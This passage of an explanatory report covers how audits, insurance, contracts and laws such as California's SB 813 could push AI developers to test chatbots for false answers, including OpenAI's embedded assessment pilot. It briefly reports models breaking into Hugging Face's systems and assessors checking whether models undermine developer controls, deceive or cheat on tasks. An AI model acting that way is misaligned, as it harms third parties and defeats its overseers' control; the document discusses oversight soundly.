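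Things can go wrong even if the audit is long enough. The developer might give the auditor a different version of Heron from the one it sells, or update the model a month later and keep using the old certificate. The insurer might have too few past claims to base its prices on, and so charge everyone the same. The accounting company might never ask for a certificate, or might sign a contract in which the developer promises only to do its best.

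The test might also cover the wrong subject. Asking Heron a thousand tax questions doesn't show whether it would write false notices about Mill Road. The insurer has no reason to require a test for that, since voters kept home by a false notice can rarely win damages. Insurance spreads the cost of legal claims, so it gives no one a reason to prevent harm that doesn't lead to claims. A certificate for election questions would need a buyer that cares about elections for other reasons, such as a government.

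### Proposals for independent checks

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and people can check against evidence. An example is "Heron got fewer than 20 of these 1,000 questions wrong before launch", whereas "We take accuracy seriously" is too vague to check. The paper's ten recommendations include a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and audit trails, which record how a developer built and tested a system. An audit trail could show whether a developer ran a test before launch or hurried through it afterwards.

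Several developers have since adopted red-teaming and rewards for finding flaws, though often in a weak form. Brundage and colleagues mention disinformation among the public's concerns about AI but concentrate on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. They acknowledge that checking claims isn't enough unless governments and standards bodies give developers a reason to behave well.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who both contributed to that work, have proposed a way to provide the reason. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. For example, the government might require chatbots to get no more than 2% of questions about voting rules wrong, and let the regulators compete to find the cheapest reliable way to test this.

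The drawback is that a company can choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments issued by the banks that paid their fees. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to withdraw the licences of regulators that do a bad job, but it can do so only if it can measure the results itself. Measuring results is feasible for voting rules but much harder for an influence operation that nobody has noticed. No government appears to have adopted the full scheme for AI.

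California has passed a law on outside verifiers that is weaker than the original version of Senate Bill 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill offered developers civil immunity for harm from any model that an approved private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as a defence against certain claims.

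The governor signed a much milder version on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers. Developers can pay verifiers at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the results. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

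The final law reduced the reward for an audit, as the example of the flour supplier whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster shows. Without a certificate, the developer faced expected damages of $36,000, which immunity would have reduced to zero. Under the final law, an audit might convince some courts that the developer had been careful. If it cut the supplier's chance of winning from 40% to 30%, the expected damages would fall to $27,000, making the audit worth $9,000 to the developer instead of $36,000. The supplier could still win if the auditor had missed an obvious flaw.

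The final law doesn't mention misinformation, although a California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft listed deepfakes among the threats from AI. The law also refers to verifiers assessing models "in operation", so a developer could wait until after launch to hire a verifier.

### Whether evaluators are independent

Outside evaluators currently see only what developers choose to show them, so they "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan told Axios. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might get less time with the next model or no access to it.

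Money can create the same pressure. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

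This is strong evidence that independent audits can change what companies do, though smoke from a chimney is easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to mislead people. California's law bans payments that depend on an audit's results, but a developer can still choose its auditor, and the auditor will want to be hired again.

OpenAI has also started an experiment with outside evaluators. In September 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for this work include time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work with the company.

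| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
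| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Apollo's access, which can include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

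*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms in more detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

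OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving from one side to the other. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment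 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Misinformation is another gap, since none of the four assessments appears to measure how often a model states falsehoods or helps with influence operations. Transluce's review of manipulation tests comes closest, but it concerns models that manipulate people, whereas the campaigner deceives people himself. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outside testing should happen during training because a dangerous model could do harm before release. That makes sense for a model that might break out of a test environment. But false notices about Mill Road can't mislead voters until somebody has access to the model, so a test just before release would still be useful.

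An assessment also has to influence decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may have little effect if developers give it little weight. Transluce's complete findings go to the board committee that can delay an OpenAI release, but the terms don't require the committee to act on them.

### Insurance against false answers

In the nineteenth century, American insurers began inspecting the steam boilers they covered, because they had to pay when one exploded. Insurers could inspect chatbots in a similar way, but many are trying to avoid the risk instead.

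In late 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", according to Policyholder Pulse. The last category normally includes defamation, so the exclusion would apply if the flour supplier sued a business whose chatbot had called her a fraudster.

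General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses like the baker's late fee. Businesses buy separate errors-and-omissions insurance for mistakes that cause such losses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley has introduced for errors-and-omissions policies.

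It isn't clear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers are moving very quickly to limit their exposure. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, writes that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. But an insurer that gets approval might not use the exclusion, and customers can object when they renew. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that some older policies don't mention AI at all, so a business may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

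A few insurers cover false output. AI Productivity describes a policy from Chaucer and other members of the Lloyd's of London market that covers hallucinations, inaccurate answers and defamation. The law firm Fenwick says exclusions are more common than explicit cover.

No insurer appears to have published premiums that fall when a model does better on a misinformation test. The nearest example is Armilla, a start-up that sells cover through Lloyd's. It told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that it assesses a model first, then compensates customers if the model's performance gets worse. This links insurance to testing, but it rewards consistency more than accuracy. If Heron had always got 4% of tax questions wrong, another year at 4% would not count as getting worse.

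Exclusions may even encourage testing. If the accounting company pays the same premium whichever version of Heron it uses, the insurer bears the cost of the errors and the company has little reason to pay for accuracy. Without this cover, the company would have to pay the $800,000 of claims itself, so it would be willing to pay up to $600,000 a year more for the careful version. It would still need a way to tell which version was the careful one, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying all the claims.

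### Business and government contracts

Customers can also include accuracy requirements in a contract. Suppose the accounting company pays $2 million a year for Heron but withholds 10% if the model gets more than 2% of its test questions wrong. The developer risks losing $200,000, which is less than the $300,000 cost of careful work. Two such contracts would make the work worthwhile, because the developer has to do it only once.

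In its standard terms, OpenAI warns customers that output may be inaccurate and leaves them to check it. Large customers can negotiate their own terms but rarely publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether these private contracts have led to more testing.

The US government publishes its terms for buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty.

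The memo requires little of a developer that already publishes a system card. Agencies must request that card or a similar document, along with usage rules, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the results of accuracy tests, but the memo doesn't set a maximum error rate. Contracts should let an agency cancel if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

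The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs staff to include minimum accuracy thresholds in invitations to bid, and it requires accuracy tests before the department starts using a system. Contractors must check every year that the system still complies. If they don't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment. These rules don't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

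The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, changed how much it demanded of contractors. Its March 2026 draft required them to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance. As with China's first draft rule, no developer could guarantee this. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft.

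The final clause, which took effect on October 19, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can still run its own tests of truthfulness and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a significant change that makes a model's output less truthful.

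These rules apply before the government uses a model, which may be long after its public release. A developer that wants federal contracts still has a reason to test early, and the baker benefits if the improvements are also made to the public version. But the truth-seeking requirement covers answers to people who want facts, so it doesn't stop the campaigner from using a model to produce misinformation.

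### Who decides what is true

Under the June draft, the GSA could test a model without giving advance notice of the test or its questions. It would have to reveal its methods only if it used the results against the contractor. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but contractors also can't find out beforehand which answers the government considers true.

The final version of the GSA clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave some room for political pressure,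 though less than the earlier drafts did.

A government has a better case for defining accuracy when it buys a model than when it regulates all models. A company that dislikes the definition can turn down the contract and still sell its model to other customers. This protection weakens if the company needs the government's business and sells the same model to everyone, because officials' preferences could then affect the answers other customers get. The company could avoid this by giving the government a separately configured version.

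A contract could also name the sources for correct answers in advance while keeping the questions secret. The accounting company could say that the tax office's published calendar settles every question about deadlines. The developer would then know how to make Heron accurate without knowing which 1,000 dates the company would check. If the two disagreed about an answer, an independent expert could compare it with the calendar. Naming a source wouldn't work for disputed questions, so for those the contract could require the model to explain the uncertainty.

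### Which measures have evidence behind them

The table separates measures already in use from those that are still proposals or not yet operating.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | Bearing on misinformation | Evidence that it has changed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance exclusions for AI | In use, but extent unclear | Defamation and injury from false answers | None published |
| Insurance for false output | On sale | Covers it directly | None published |
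| Federal purchasing rules | In force | Answers to factual questions | None yet |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Pilot just beginning | A review of manipulation tests | None yet |
| California's SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Not named | None yet |
| Regulatory markets | Proposal | Depends on the results a government chooses | None for AI |

The Energy Department may be the first to produce useful evidence, because its contractors have to recheck their systems every year. If it tested all those systems with the same questions in 2027 and 2028 and published the error rates, outsiders could see whether the models were improving. To find out whether the contracts caused any improvement, it would also need to use the same questions to test similar models that developers hadn't sold to the government.
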